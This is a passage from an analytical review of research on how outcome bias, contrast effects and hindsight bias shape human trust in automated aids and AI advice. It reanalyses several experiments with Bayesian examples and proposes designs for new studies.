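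Behaviour in a game with real stakes gives more support to the idea that people attend to endings. In *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024) had 88 people play 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human opponents. In each round, players picked a move, saw an algorithm's recommendation and then kept or changed their move. Always following the algorithm would have raised a player's share of wins from 30.8% to 35.2%.

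After following the advice, players rejected it in the next round 21% of the time if they had won and 33% of the time if they had lost. This difference is not evidence of outcome bias, because the players had made the move the algorithm recommended, so a loss meant the advice had been bad. The rounds in which players kept their own move are more useful, because rock-paper-scissors has three possible results. When a player wins with a different move, the recommended one would have either drawn or lost, so the algorithm's performance can differ even when the player's result is the same.

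After such wins, players were about as likely to reject the next piece of advice whether the algorithm's move would have drawn or lost (p = .667). After losing with their own move, they were less likely to reject the advice again if the algorithm's move would have won than if it would have drawn. A player trying to learn how good the algorithm was should have used the information in both situations, but these players seem to have considered how the algorithm's move would have turned out only when their own had ended badly. In Baron and Hershey's monetary gambles, by contrast, participants judged a choice more favorably when the rejected option turned out poorly.

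Unlike two-choice tasks, the game includes rounds in which players rejected advice that would have drawn and then either won or lost. The advice was equally good in both cases. The coefficients that Gill and colleagues report imply that the odds of rejecting advice again were about 1.5 times as high after a win as after a loss, though they did not test this difference. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the outcome, because the outcome also determined whether the player had done better or worse than the algorithm would have. Players have good reason to consider this when deciding whether to use their own judgement or the algorithm's next time.

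The problem is built into all tasks of this kind. The person's first answer, the advice and the decision to follow it together determine the result, so an experimenter who changes the result must change one of them. Surgery is different because luck also affects the outcome after the decision is made. An experiment on aids could add luck in the same way. After each trial, participants would learn whether they and the aid had been right, and a random draw with announced odds would then decide whether a wrong final answer cost them five dollars or nothing. The size of the loss would carry no information about the aid, the participant or how much help to expect in future. If trust still fell further after errors that cost money than after errors that didn't, that would be outcome bias by Baron and Hershey's standard.

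## Contrast effects: judging the aid against oneself or another adviser

Interviewers tend to rate an average candidate higher after seeing two weak candidates than after seeing two strong ones. Wexley, Yukl and colleagues measured this contrast effect in a 1972 interview study, which Yang and colleagues cite. Fick's 1978 overview of interviewing research, *Enkele aspekte in verband met Onderhoudvoering*, reports that the effect was strongest for average applicants. It also cites a 1963 finding that interviewers accept more people if they see the weak candidates before the good ones than in the reverse order. Most of this evidence came from experiments. *The contrast effect in a competency based situational interview*, a study of airline recruitment, notes that researchers had assumed the effect without measuring it in real interviews.

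Judgements can also move in the opposite direction. If a lecturer gave an excellent talk last week, students may rate this week's dull one generously because they still think of her as a good speaker (an assimilation effect), or harshly because it falls so far short (a contrast effect). *Effects of Previous Performance on Evaluations of Present Performance* describes strong theoretical and empirical support for both. A researcher who chose between them after seeing the data could explain almost any result, so it matters that Yang and colleagues specified a direction in their hypotheses.

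In the interview studies, people judge a series of candidates, and the earlier ones provide no information about how good the current one is. Yang and colleagues instead compare the aid's answer with the participant's own answer to the same question. Whether the participant was right is informative, because people are more likely to be wrong when a question is hard.

An experiment closer to the interview studies would give some people a good aid and others a poor one, then give everyone the same second aid. If contrast affects trust, the second aid should seem worse to people who started with the good one. Ordinary learning could not easily explain that result, because using a good aid gives people, if anything, more reason to expect the next one to be good.

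### Being right and disagreeing

In a task with only two possible answers, whether the person was right is tied to whether they agreed with the aid:

| | Person agreed with the aid | Person disagreed with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right | Person right | Person wrong |
| Aid wrong | Person wrong | Person right |

Yang and colleagues expected a contrast effect to move trust more in two cases, both in the right-hand column. Their hypotheses therefore amount to a single prediction, that trust moves more when the person and the aid disagreed, which can be stated without mentioning the person's performance.

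Disagreement could have this effect without any comparison of abilities. People may think harder about advice that conflicts with their own answer than about advice that confirms it, and so take more notice when they learn whether the advice was right.

Disagreement also changes what people expect from the feedback. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time, the aid is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The aid is then right in 90% of the cases where they agree but only 63% of the cases where they disagree. If trust moves in proportion to surprise, a success after disagreement should raise it almost four times as much as a success after agreement. But a failure after disagreement should lower it less than a failure after agreement, because the person already doubted the advice. Surprise would therefore produce the contrast pattern after successes and the reverse after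 failures.

The 2021 results fit this account about as well as they fit a contrast effect, since the predicted difference was clear after right advice but only marginal after wrong advice. Yang and colleagues' test for wrong advice left out the trials on which participants rejected the bad advice and kept their right answer. Those trials had the sharpest contrast between a successful person and a failing aid, yet trust fell by only 3.7 points, compared with 4.2 points when both were wrong throughout. Ending with the right answer may have softened the fall, but a strong contrast effect should have offset this.

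A task with three or more possible answers would partly solve the problem. When the aid is wrong, a person who disagrees with it could be either right or wrong, so an experimenter could vary the person's performance while holding disagreement constant. This wouldn't work when the aid is right, because anyone who disagrees with it must be wrong.

### What a hard question reveals about the aid

Even if trust does respond to the person's own performance, the response may be sensible. A correct answer to a hard question is stronger evidence of an aid's ability than a correct answer to an easy one. People often can't tell how hard a question was, but their own success or failure gives them a clue.

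The following numbers are illustrative. Half the questions are easy and half are hard. People correctly answer 90% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones. A good aid is right on 98% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones, and a poor aid is right on 90% and 50%. The user starts by thinking her aid is equally likely to be good or poor. Among questions of the same difficulty, her errors are independent of the aid's.

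If she gets a question right, there is a 64% chance that it was easy. If she gets it wrong, there is an 83% chance that it was hard. Averaging over easy and hard questions with these weights gives the probability that each kind of aid is right:

| The user's answer | Good aid is right | Poor aid is right | Change in belief that the aid is good, after a success | Change after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
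| Right | 91.6% | 75.7% | +4.7 points | −24.2 points |
| Wrong | 83.0% | 56.7% | +9.4 points | −21.8 points |

The last two columns follow from Bayes' rule. They show the pattern Yang and colleagues predicted from the contrast effect, although this user is only learning how good the aid is. When she was wrong, the question was probably hard, and the aid's success is stronger evidence that it is good because a good aid's advantage is larger on hard questions. When she was right, the question was probably easy, and the aid's failure is stronger evidence that it is poor. A poor aid is five times as likely as a good one to fail on an easy question, but only two and a half times as likely to fail on a hard one.

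The differences are also about the size that Yang and colleagues observed. The good aid is right 89% of the time and the poor one 70%, so when the user changes her belief about which aid she has, her estimate of its accuracy changes too. After a success, the estimate rises by 0.9 points if she was right and 1.8 if she was wrong. After a failure, it falls by 4.6 points if she was right and 4.1 if she was wrong. In the trials that Yang and colleagues compared, the corresponding changes in trust were rises of 1.2 and 1.9 points and falls of 5.0 and 4.2. The close match is partly luck, since other reasonable numbers would give larger or smaller changes and a trust rating is not an estimate of accuracy. But the match does mean that differences this small are not enough to establish a bias.

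The pattern depends on what the user believes about how aids fail. If machines found all questions equally difficult, her own answer would tell her nothing about the aid, and both differences would disappear. Other beliefs would reverse them:

- **Good aids are better mainly on easy questions.** Suppose a good aid is right on 98% of easy questions and 55% of hard ones, and a poor aid on 80% and 50%. A success now raises her belief by 4.4 points if she was right and only 3.1 if she was wrong.
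- **Good aids are equally reliable on everything.** Suppose a good aid is right on 90% of both kinds of question, while a poor one is right on 85% of easy ones and 50% of hard ones. A failure now lowers her belief by 23.3 points if she was right and by 31.5 if she was wrong.

Yang and colleagues did not ask participants what they believed about this, so their results can't show whether participants were learning sensibly. One way to find out would be to compare people who picked the right picture with people who picked the wrong one, when both groups saw the same pair and received the same advice. If participants can already tell how hard a pair is, their own answer shouldn't affect what they learn about the aid, but a contrast effect should still appear.

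### Errors on easy tasks

The example assumes that people penalise an aid more for failing at something easy. Experimenters have tested this with an automated target-detection aid that missed targets only on easy trials for some participants and only on difficult trials for others. People whose aid failed on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on difficult trials, and they performed worse overall. In a second experiment, the aid made errors either on difficult trials alone or on both easy and difficult ones. Errors on easy trials again reduced trust, whether they were misses or false alarms.

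In the first experiment, participants rejected the aid's help on the trials where it did not miss targets. They seem to have assumed that an aid that fails at easy tasks must also fail at hard ones. This assumption is usually sensible about people, and the illustrative example rests on the same assumption about aids, but it was wrong about this aid. The experimenters suggest telling operators specifically where an aid is weak, so that they don't have to rely on this inference.

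Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested a generative AI tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. They expected errors on easy tasks to reduce reliance more than errors on hard tasks, partly because two earlier research groups had found that people judge a system to be less accurate when it fails at something easy. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. The errors were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, knowing that each success would earn them $0.50.

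More errors led to lower bids, with averages of 27, 24 and 21 cents for one, three and five errors. People who had seen the tool fail on simple diagrams bid 23 cents on average, compared with 25 cents for those who had seen it fail on complex ones, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = .161). The data are still compatible with a true difference of about three cents, as large as the effect of two additional errors.

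The tool's errors varied in difficulty, but participants in this experiment did not draw the diagrams themselves, so they had no answers of their own to compare with the tool's. The small difference therefore counts somewhat against the idea that people adjust their trust according to how hard a task was. But participants saw a summary of the tool's results, including its error rate, before bidding, so they had little need to infer its quality from the kind of mistake it made. The diagrams also appeared in order of difficulty, from simplest to most complex or the reverse, which made the pattern of errors easy to spot. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may accept a tool with unusual weaknesses as long as those weaknesses are clear.

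Errors on easy tasks did have a worse effect on another measure. Before and after the experiment, participants rated how useful they expected AI to be, and their ratings changed less favourably if they had seen errors on simple diagrams (p = .036).

### When the pharmacist was wrong too

The 2026 pharmacy study by Kim and colleagues provides another test of the contrast effect. In 93% of its errors, the pill-recognition system confused two pills of the same colour and shape. In one block, pharmacists always saw the system's output, which compared the pills' imprint, colour, shape and scoring and marked matches with green ticks and mismatches with red crosses. In the other block, the system showed output only when its result conflicted with the pharmacist's decision, interrupting with a message that asked them to confirm or change it.

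The timing of the advice made little difference on average. Trust ratings changed by 6.1 points per trial when the output was always visible and by 5.6 points when it appeared only if the system disagreed (p = .06). But within the disagreement-only block, trust changed by 15.8 points when the system interrupted and by only 2.8 when it did not. Kim and colleagues conclude that interruptions based on disagreement may strongly influence trust.

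A simpler explanation for most of that gap is probably that the pharmacists were usually right, so the system was usually wrong when it disagreed with them. By Kim and colleagues' counts, the system was wrong on 81% of the trials where it interrupted and on about 1% of those where it didn't interrupt. The comparison is therefore largely between the system's failures and its successes, and failures changed trust much more in both blocks.

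A fairer test compares trials on which the system performed equally well. The table gives the average changes in trust for the block with interruptions. The numbers of observations, in brackets, are as Kim and colleagues report them.

| Bottle | System | Pharmacist first right | Pharmacist first wrong | Direction fits a contrast effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly filled | Right | +1.9 (2,742) | +0.1 (99) | No |
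| Wrongly filled | Right | +1.6 (950) | +2.8 (95) | Yes |
| Correctly filled | Wrong | −18.1 (68) | −11.1 (22) | Yes |
| Wrongly filled | Wrong | −9.0 (769) | −11.5 (29) | No |

Two of the four differences are in the direction a contrast effect predicts, and two are in the opposite direction. Only one is statistically significant. When the system wrongly rejected a correctly filled bottle, trust fell by about seven points more if the pharmacist had rightly accepted it than if the pharmacist had made the same mistake (p = .009). The confidence interval for this difference is wide, from about 1 to 14 points.

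Kim and colleagues offer two explanations for the significant result. When the pharmacist and the system both wrongly rejected a bottle, the pharmacist may have blamed the system less because they shared the error. When the pharmacist had been right, the system's false alarm interrupted the pharmacist, which made the system's error hard to miss and forced the pharmacist to reconsider.

Trust fell slightly more when the pharmacist and the system both approved a wrongly filled bottle than when only the system did, although the difference was not significant. If sharing an error generally protected trust, trust should have fallen less in this case too. Pharmacists may find it harder to forgive a system for missing a dangerous mistake that they also missed, because that is when they most needed its help.

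In the block with constantly visible output, trust fell by 16.0 points when the system wrongly rejected a correctly filled bottle, even though nothing interrupted the pharmacist. The fall after an interruption was only about two points larger, so most of the seven-point difference seems to come from something else, such as disagreement, shared blame or the difficulty of the picture. This estimate of the interruption's effect is rough because the block with constantly visible output also includes trials on which the pharmacist agreed with the system. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot separate the effects of disagreement and interruption.

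A more basic problem is the small number of observations. Pharmacists and the system made the same error only 22 times on one type of bottle and 29 times on the other, an average of less than once per pharmacist for each type. A few pharmacists with unusually large or small reactions could have produced the difference.

It is also unclear which counts belong to which type of bottle. The design called for 16 errors on correctly filled bottles and 5 on wrongly filled ones in each block, or about 800 and 250 across all 50 pharmacists. But in their table, Kim and colleagues list the larger count under wrongly filled bottles, with 798 errors on those and 90 on correctly filled ones in the block with interruptions. Yet in the text, they report an average fall of 17.8 points for correctly filled bottles with a confidence interval of about 1.2 points on either side, which would be far too narrow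 for 90 observations.

Kim and colleagues may have printed the two counts in the wrong rows, which would also fit the pharmacists' own errors. The pharmacists made a mistake on 24% of the 90 bottles and on about 4% of the 798, which is close to their error rate on correctly filled bottles when the system was right. Swapping the counts would still leave far fewer system errors on wrongly filled bottles than the design called for. If the row labels are wrong instead, the significant difference might concern wrongly filled bottles. In either case, the difference would rest on fewer than 30 shared errors.

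### An AI that does worse than its user

In tasks with a numerical answer, researchers can measure how much better or worse an AI did than its user. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues had 1,511 people predict whether couples who had met at speed-dating events would want a second date. Participants gave a probability for each couple, saw an AI's prediction and then revised their own. About half learned each couple's decision before predicting the next one.

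Ahn and colleagues measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI:

Weight of advice = (first prediction − final prediction) / (first prediction − AI's prediction)

Someone who starts at 40%, sees the AI predict 80% and settles on 60% has a weight of 0.5. A negative weight means the person moved away from the AI's prediction. This happened in 6.6% of cases with feedback and 3.2% without it, even though feedback increased reliance on average.

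If participants had followed the AI and it had done worse than their own first prediction, they relied on it less for the next couple. This happened only in the group that received feedback (p < .001), which makes sense because the others couldn't know that the AI had done worse. The analysis was exploratory, but the comparison between the groups makes it unlikely that the result simply reflects differences in how readily people follow advice.

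The result looks like a contrast effect, but comparing the AI with oneself is not an error when deciding how much to rely on it. Someone who is right 60% of the time should give a lot of weight to an AI that is right 80% of the time, while someone who is right 95% of the time should give it less. People who learn that they are better at the task than they thought should rely on the AI less, even if their opinion of the AI stays the same.

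A sensible learner would have less reason to react differently depending on whether she had followed the advice, because comparing the AI's prediction with her own first prediction is equally informative in both cases. Yet the drop in reliance that Ahn and colleagues report comes from the combination of following the AI and being worse off for it. This is closer to the reaction to being misled in the 2021 experiment than to a pure contrast effect. The analysis also uses only the difference between the AI's error and the person's, so we can't tell from it whether people were reacting to how badly the AI did or to how much better they had done themselves.

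A single date is also weak evidence about who made the better prediction. Suppose the AI gives a couple a 70% chance of meeting again, the participant says 40%, and the couple don't meet again. The AI has the larger error, but if its probabilities are accurate, three in ten couples given a 70% chance won't meet again. In this experiment, the AI's predictions were better on average than participants' first predictions, so people who relied on it less after one bad result were often giving up useful advice.

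### Another adviser's mistakes

A contrast effect could also arise between an AI and another adviser. An AI that catches a human expert's mistake, for example, might look better by comparison. Dennis Kim, who was not involved in the pharmacy studies, led a group at Colorado State University that tested this in two settings.

In the first study, reported in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows* (Kim, Daneshi and colleagues, 2026), 157 online participants played a student planning courses with an adviser. In half of the versions, the student picked an invalid course and the adviser initially missed this. An AI assistant then caught the mistake, either because it was monitoring the conversation or because the adviser had asked it to check. In a version without AI, the adviser found the mistake by checking a rule book. Everyone ended up with a valid schedule.

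Participants trusted the adviser much less when the adviser made a mistake. Without AI, the average rating was 63.9 out of 100 with a mistake and 84.6 without one. But participants did not trust the AI significantly more when it caught the mistake. This is surprising, because catching a mistake is direct evidence that the AI works, which should raise trust even without a contrast effect.

The researchers suggest that participants saw the human adviser as the person responsible, and may have regarded the AI's check as a routine procedure that gave them little to judge. They did not ask participants who was responsible. They also point out that the AI was always right. Only 109 people saw a version with AI, so the study had about a 73% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

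In the second setting, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine having an ultrasound scan for a blood clot in the leg. A technician made either two mistakes or none. In some versions, an AI confirmed each good scan and pointed out each bad one, so it gave feedback whether or not the technician made mistakes. When the researchers combined these data with those from the advising study, an expert's mistakes again lowered trust in the expert but had no detectable effect on how trustworthy people found the AI (p = .88).

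The combined result averages over a possible difference between the settings. In the medical study, people trusted the AI's information slightly more when the technician made mistakes. On a seven-point scale, average trust was 5.29 with mistakes and 5.00 without when the AI monitored automatically, and 5.19 and 4.67 when the technician asked for its help. The average effect across both studies was close to zero, so trust in the AI's information must have been slightly lower after mistakes in the advising study. The difference between the settings was close to significant before correction for multiple tests (p = .056) and clearly not significant afterwards.

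The medical results therefore lean towards contrast and the advising results towards assimilation, but neither tendency is reliable. Even a reliable increase in the medical study would be hard to interpret, because the AI had problems to catch only when the technician made mistakes. To isolate a contrast effect, a study would have to keep the AI's work the same in every version and have the technician make mistakes on a part of the job that the AI does not check.

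## Hindsight bias: a proposed effect in search of a test

Hindsight bias, or seeing an event as more predictable once it has happened, is the one effect that Yang and colleagues named but did not test.

Research on hindsight bias goes back to Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in a medical journal in 2003. Students in Israel read a short account of the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimated how likely each of four endings had been. Those who read only the account gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, compared with 57.2% among those whose version also reported that the British had won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Reporting an ending raised its estimated probability every time, by 10.8 points on average, even though most of the reported endings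 were false.

Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The account said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who had read of a British victory rated the relevance of this line at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory.

In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students who had read an ending to answer as they would have if they had not known it. Their estimates for the reported endings were still 9.2 points too high on average. Researchers call this method the hypothetical design. It compares groups because participants make no estimate before learning the ending.

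In the other standard method, the memory design, people make an estimate before they learn the outcome. Fischhoff describes a study in which people estimated the chances of various events on President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months after the trips, the same people tried to recall their estimates. They remembered their estimates as higher than they had been for events they believed had happened, and lower for events they believed had not.

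*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault and colleagues, 2004) combined 252 effect sizes from 95 studies and found an average d of 0.39. If estimates follow a bell curve, the average person who knows the outcome gives it a higher probability than about 65% of people who don't. In *The hindsight bias*, Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) had earlier found an effect of r = .17 across 122 studies and called it small. That is equivalent to a d of about 0.35, so the two analyses nearly agree. In the 2004 analysis, studies that tried to reduce the bias did not get smaller effects.

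Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of d = 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, ran the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although pooling all their comparisons gave a d of 0.12. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online register of replications, lists another failed replication from 2024, but its result is worded so similarly to the Brazilian one that both may come from the same data.

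### A probability or a verdict

Suppose an aid estimates a 10% chance of frost overnight and advises a grower to leave her seedlings uncovered. She agrees with the estimate. Covering the seedlings would cost $50 in labour, and a frost would destroy $100 worth of plants if they were uncovered, so leaving them uncovered makes sense whenever the chance of frost is below 50%. There is a frost that night.

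If the grower said 10% but now remembers saying 40%, she shows hindsight bias. She can still think the advice was good, because even at 40% the expected loss was only $40, and then she shows no outcome bias. If she correctly remembers saying 10% but calls the advice bad because her plants died, she shows outcome bias without hindsight bias.

A trust rating is more like a judgment of the aid than an estimate of probability, so hindsight could affect it only indirectly, by changing what the user thinks she or the aid should have known.

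### Two routes to lower trust

After an automated aid fails, the right answer can look obvious. The user may conclude that any competent aid would have found it, and so lose more trust in the aid than she should. After a success, she may feel that she already knew the answer, so the aid seems to have added nothing and her trust rises less than it should.

Both routes follow if hindsight makes hard questions look easy. Take the illustrative user from the discussion of contrast effects, who thinks her aid is equally likely to be good (98% right on easy questions, 80% on hard ones) or poor (90% and 50%). Suppose she faces a hard question. Bayes' rule gives these changes in her belief that the aid is good:

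| How the question looks once she knows the answer | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, as it was | +11.5 points | −21.4 points |
| Easy, in hindsight | +2.1 points | −33.3 points |

Hindsight removes most of the credit for the success and makes the fall after the failure half as large again.

The prediction for failures is less certain than this example suggests, because Fischhoff's own argument about learning implies the opposite. He thought that people who underestimate how much the past surprised them will find little reason to change their ideas. A user who believes she half expected the aid's error may see nothing new in it and leave her trust unchanged. Both arguments imply that trust will rise less after successes, so they conflict only over failures.

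Hindsight bias should also be strongest after failures. Fischhoff found that telling people an outcome had occurred multiplied their estimate of its odds by a larger factor when the outcome had seemed less likely, and errors are the unlikely outcome when an aid is reliable.

Trust ratings alone can't show whether hindsight bias acts by either route. It would produce large falls and small rises in trust, but so would negativity bias or careful learning about a reliable aid. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to ask users, before they learn the answer, how likely the aid is to be right, and later ask them to recall that estimate. The 2021 experiment recorded neither the estimates nor the recollections.

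Yang and colleagues found that trust rose less after correct advice when participants had already picked the right picture. They attribute this to the contrast effect, but hindsight may also have contributed. Some participants had presumably guessed, and once the feedback confirmed their choice, they may have felt they had known the answer all along and hadn't needed the aid. Asking them afterwards to recall their first confidence rating would have tested this.

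### The closest evidence

Four searches in December 2026 found no direct test of whether hindsight bias affects trust in automated aids or AI advice. Two searches covered the web, one covered a preprint archive and one covered the medical database PubMed. Four searches are too few to rule out such a test.

Researchers have already used several parts of a hindsight test. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports how accurate people thought an AI was when it classified someone as over or under 21. After an "over 21" recommendation, people who had received extra information put its accuracy at 70.9% on average, compared with 65.1% for the others. The speed-dating experiment by Ahn and colleagues compared people who learned the outcomes with people who didn't, as a hindsight study must.

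*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) compares people's confidence in an AI before and after a task. Those who received advice from the AI were more confident in the AI afterwards. This shows a change of opinion, which is different from misremembering the earlier opinion.

The nearest thing to a full test is *Hindsight Bias and Trust in Government*. On 15 March 2020, at the start of the Covid-19 outbreak, Herz, Kistler and colleagues (2022) asked Americans how strict the restrictions should be and how often they trusted the federal government to do what is right. A month later, 805 of them answered the trust question again, said what they now thought the government should have done in March, and tried to recall their original answers for 25 cents per correct one.

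On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the strictest policy, people's original answers averaged 0.61. They later thought 0.76 would have been right, and they remembered having said 0.70. Those with more hindsight bias tended to lose more trust, but the correlation was weak (r = −.09).

Herz and colleagues also varied the bias experimentally. They asked a random half of the respondents for their current view before the recall question, expecting this to interfere with memory, and asked the other half in the reverse order. Giving the current view first increased hindsight bias by 36%, and trust fell by an extra 0.14 standard deviations. Because the order was random, frustrated citizens claiming they had known better all along can't explain this result.

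The effect on trust is only just significant on one test (p = .047) and not on another (p = .099). Herz and colleagues estimate that one standard deviation more hindsight bias would reduce the change in trust by 0.63 standard deviations. But their figures imply that the question order moved hindsight bias by only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the estimate extrapolates to a shift about five times as large. It also assumes that the order affected trust only through hindsight. They find that none of the several alternative explanations they consider fits all their results, but acknowledge that they can't rule out others.

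They predict that trust will rise less or fall more than it would without the bias, which matches the two routes. They also cite a laboratory study in which people with more hindsight bias delegated less than they should have, and delegating is similar to relying on an aid. But their respondents were recalling opinions from a month earlier, after weeks of alarming news. Someone who gets feedback on an aid within seconds may remember her estimate too well to show much hindsight bias.

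### A design that would work

A direct test could use the memory design:

1. The user rates her trust in the aid, sees its advice on a new case and states the probability that the advice is right.
2. A random half of the users learn whether it was right.
3. After some unrelated work, all users try to recall the probability they gave, with a small payment for accuracy.
4. All users rate their trust again.

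The users who don't learn the answer show how much memory drifts by itself. Consider everyone who first said 80%. In Fischhoff's first experiment, reporting an outcome roughly doubled its odds on average. If that held here, users who learned that the advice was right would remember odds of 8 to 1 instead of 4 to 1, or 89%. Those who learned that it was wrong would remember odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. Suppose that ordinary forgetting also lowers every recalled figure by two points:

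| What the user learned | First estimate | Recalled estimate | Difference due to hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 78% | |
| The advice was right | 80% | 87% | +9 points |
| The advice was wrong | 80% | 65% | −13 points |

The next step is to test whether these shifts predict the trust adjustments. Suppose two users both said 80% and the advice was wrong. One remembers saying 80%, and her trust falls by 4 points. The other remembers saying 60%, and his trust falls by 7. If this pattern held generally, each point of shift in memory would add 0.15 points to the fall in trust, and the average shift of 13 points would add about two. If Fischhoff's argument about surprise is right, the user who remembers saying 60% should lose less trust than the other.

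Likewise, after correct advice, trust might rise by 2 points for someone who remembers saying 80% and by 1.5 points for someone who remembers saying 90%. Each percentage point of hindsight bias would then reduce the rise by 0.05 points, for an average reduction of about half a point.

The test has to compare users who gave the same first estimate. A user who said 95% will be more surprised by a failure than one who said 60%, and also has more room to revise her memory of the estimate downwards. Large shifts in remembered estimates and large falls in trust would then occur together even if hindsight had no effect on trust.

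Recall also captures only part of the bias. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, distinguish distorted memory from beliefs about how likely the event objectively was and about one's own ability to predict it. The failure route depends on thinking that the right answer could have been found, and the success route on thinking "I could have done that myself." A test should therefore also ask users to estimate, before and after they learn the outcome, how likely a good aid would be to get the case right and how likely they would be to get it right alone.

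The study would have to be large. With one case per user and an effect as large as Guilbault and colleagues found, it would need a little over 100 users per group for an 80% chance of detecting the memory shift. Detecting a link to trust as weak as the correlation in the government study would take almost 1,000 informed users. Asking each user about many cases would reduce these numbers, but users who expected the recall question might start memorising their answers.

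### By-product of learning, or error?

Some psychologists think hindsight bias is a side effect of a useful process, updating knowledge after feedback. Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000) propose in *Hindsight Bias: A By-product of Knowledge Updating* that people who can't retrieve an earlier judgement reconstruct it from what they know now. Feedback has improved that knowledge, so the reconstruction is closer to the truth than the original judgement was.

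Suppose a pharmacist learns that an automated aid often confuses two similar white tablets. She is then asked how likely she had thought the aid was to identify one of them correctly. Instead of recalling her earlier estimate, she makes a new one using what she has just learned, and her answer is too low. What she learned distorts her memory of the estimate but will improve her next prediction about those tablets.

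Experiments support the link with learning. Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Updating in Real-World Estimation*, found that the usual procedure for producing hindsight bias also taught people something they could apply elsewhere. The bias appeared even when people learned the true values of other objects in the same domain rather than the ones they had judged. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a later study by three of the same researchers and a colleague, found that the bias occurred together with better estimates for new objects.

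Hedden (2019), in *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, goes further and argues that the shift itself is often rational. People can learn something from an outcome about what evidence was available beforehand, since evidence usually points towards the truth. They can also learn how strongly that evidence supported the outcome, because they are often unsure how to interpret it.

For example, a user looks at a blurred picture and can't tell whether the aid has a 20% or a 60% chance of being wrong about it. She considers both readings equally plausible, so her estimate is 40%. The aid then turns out to be wrong, which is three times as likely under the 60% reading. She should now give that reading a probability of 75%, which raises her estimate of how strongly the picture pointed to an error from 40% to 50%. This change is correct reasoning, but it would look like hindsight bias in an experiment.

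Fischhoff accepted that someone who had seen several identical wars could properly revise the odds after learning how another one ended. He doubted that this explained his results, but found it hard to say how far the revisions were justified, because nobody can assign a correct probability to a unique event. An aid that makes the same kind of recommendation many times is much more like the series of identical wars than a unique event.

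Hedden's argument is strongest against the hypothetical design, where people judge what the evidence supported. In the memory design, users recall a number they actually gave, so a user who said 40% and remembers 50% is wrong.

The blog post *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* challenges even this reply. It argues that after an event happens, people who are unsure what they thought, and who trust their own judgement, should raise their estimate of how much they expected it. A commenter objected that later events can't change the earlier probability. That is true, but the event can still be evidence of what probability someone gave it before, if they have forgotten.

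But the clue justifies only a small shift. Suppose a well-calibrated user gave the aid a 60% chance of being right on half the cases and 80% on the other half, and can't remember which number she gave for a particular case. Without knowing the outcome, her best guess is 70%. Once she learns that the advice was right, her best guess rises to 71.4%, because more of the correct advice came from the cases where she said 80%. This guess is accurate on average, since her original estimates for all the correct advice averaged 71.4%. If she consistently remembered 80% for these cases, she would be wrong, even if she had learned sensibly from the feedback.

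Misremembering an earlier estimate does not necessarily lead a user to misplace trust. *Finding Error* (Sanchirico, 2003) distinguishes hindsight about one's own estimates from hindsight about other people's, and defends some use of outcomes in judging others. A user judging an aid is in a similar position to someone judging another person, because she may not know what information the aid had. Learning could also produce the predicted correlation even if false memory has no effect on trust, because users who learn the most from a failure may both lose the most trust and reconstruct their earlier estimates least accurately.

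A reminder would help separate these explanations. Just before the second trust rating, a random half of the informed users would see the probability they had originally given. This would correct their memory without telling them anything new about the aid or undoing what they had learned. If their trust then fell less after failures and rose more after successes than the other half's, false memory would be part of the cause. If the reminder made no difference, hindsight could still affect trust through the belief that the answer had been obvious, which users can hold even while looking at their original estimate of 80%.

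## How far the experiments resemble classic judgement research, and whether calibration suffers

Baron and Hershey's students read about a physician they would never meet and judged one decision he had already made. In the 2021 experiment by Yang and colleagues, participants judged an aid they were about to use again, and did so 40 times. The two studies differ in other ways too:

| | Baron and Hershey's surgery case | The 2021 picture-recognition experiment |
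|---|---|---|
| What people judge | A human's past decision | A machine they will keep using |
| Number of ratings | One per story | 40, with feedback before each |
| The odds of success | Stated in the story | Unknown at the start |
| The rater's role | Bystander | User who makes the final choice |
| What settles the outcome | The researchers, who present it as luck | The participant's final choice |
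| What the rater can lose | Nothing | Part of a bonus of $1 to $5 |

Unlike a student's rating of the physician, each trust rating builds on the one before. An outcome can therefore distort trust on one trial and have little effect ten trials later, a change that researchers can't observe with a one-off story. Repetition also makes it harder for participants to be consistent. Many of Baron and Hershey's students remembered their earlier answer, but someone who completes 40 trials in about nine minutes is unlikely to remember how far they moved the slider after the last similar error.

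Users also share responsibility for the result. A participant who gives up a right answer on the aid's advice has made a mistake too, and may feel regret or look for something to blame, which gives them a reason to adjust their rating that a bystander doesn't have. Even if outcomes reliably affect trust, the cause could therefore differ from that in the surgery case.

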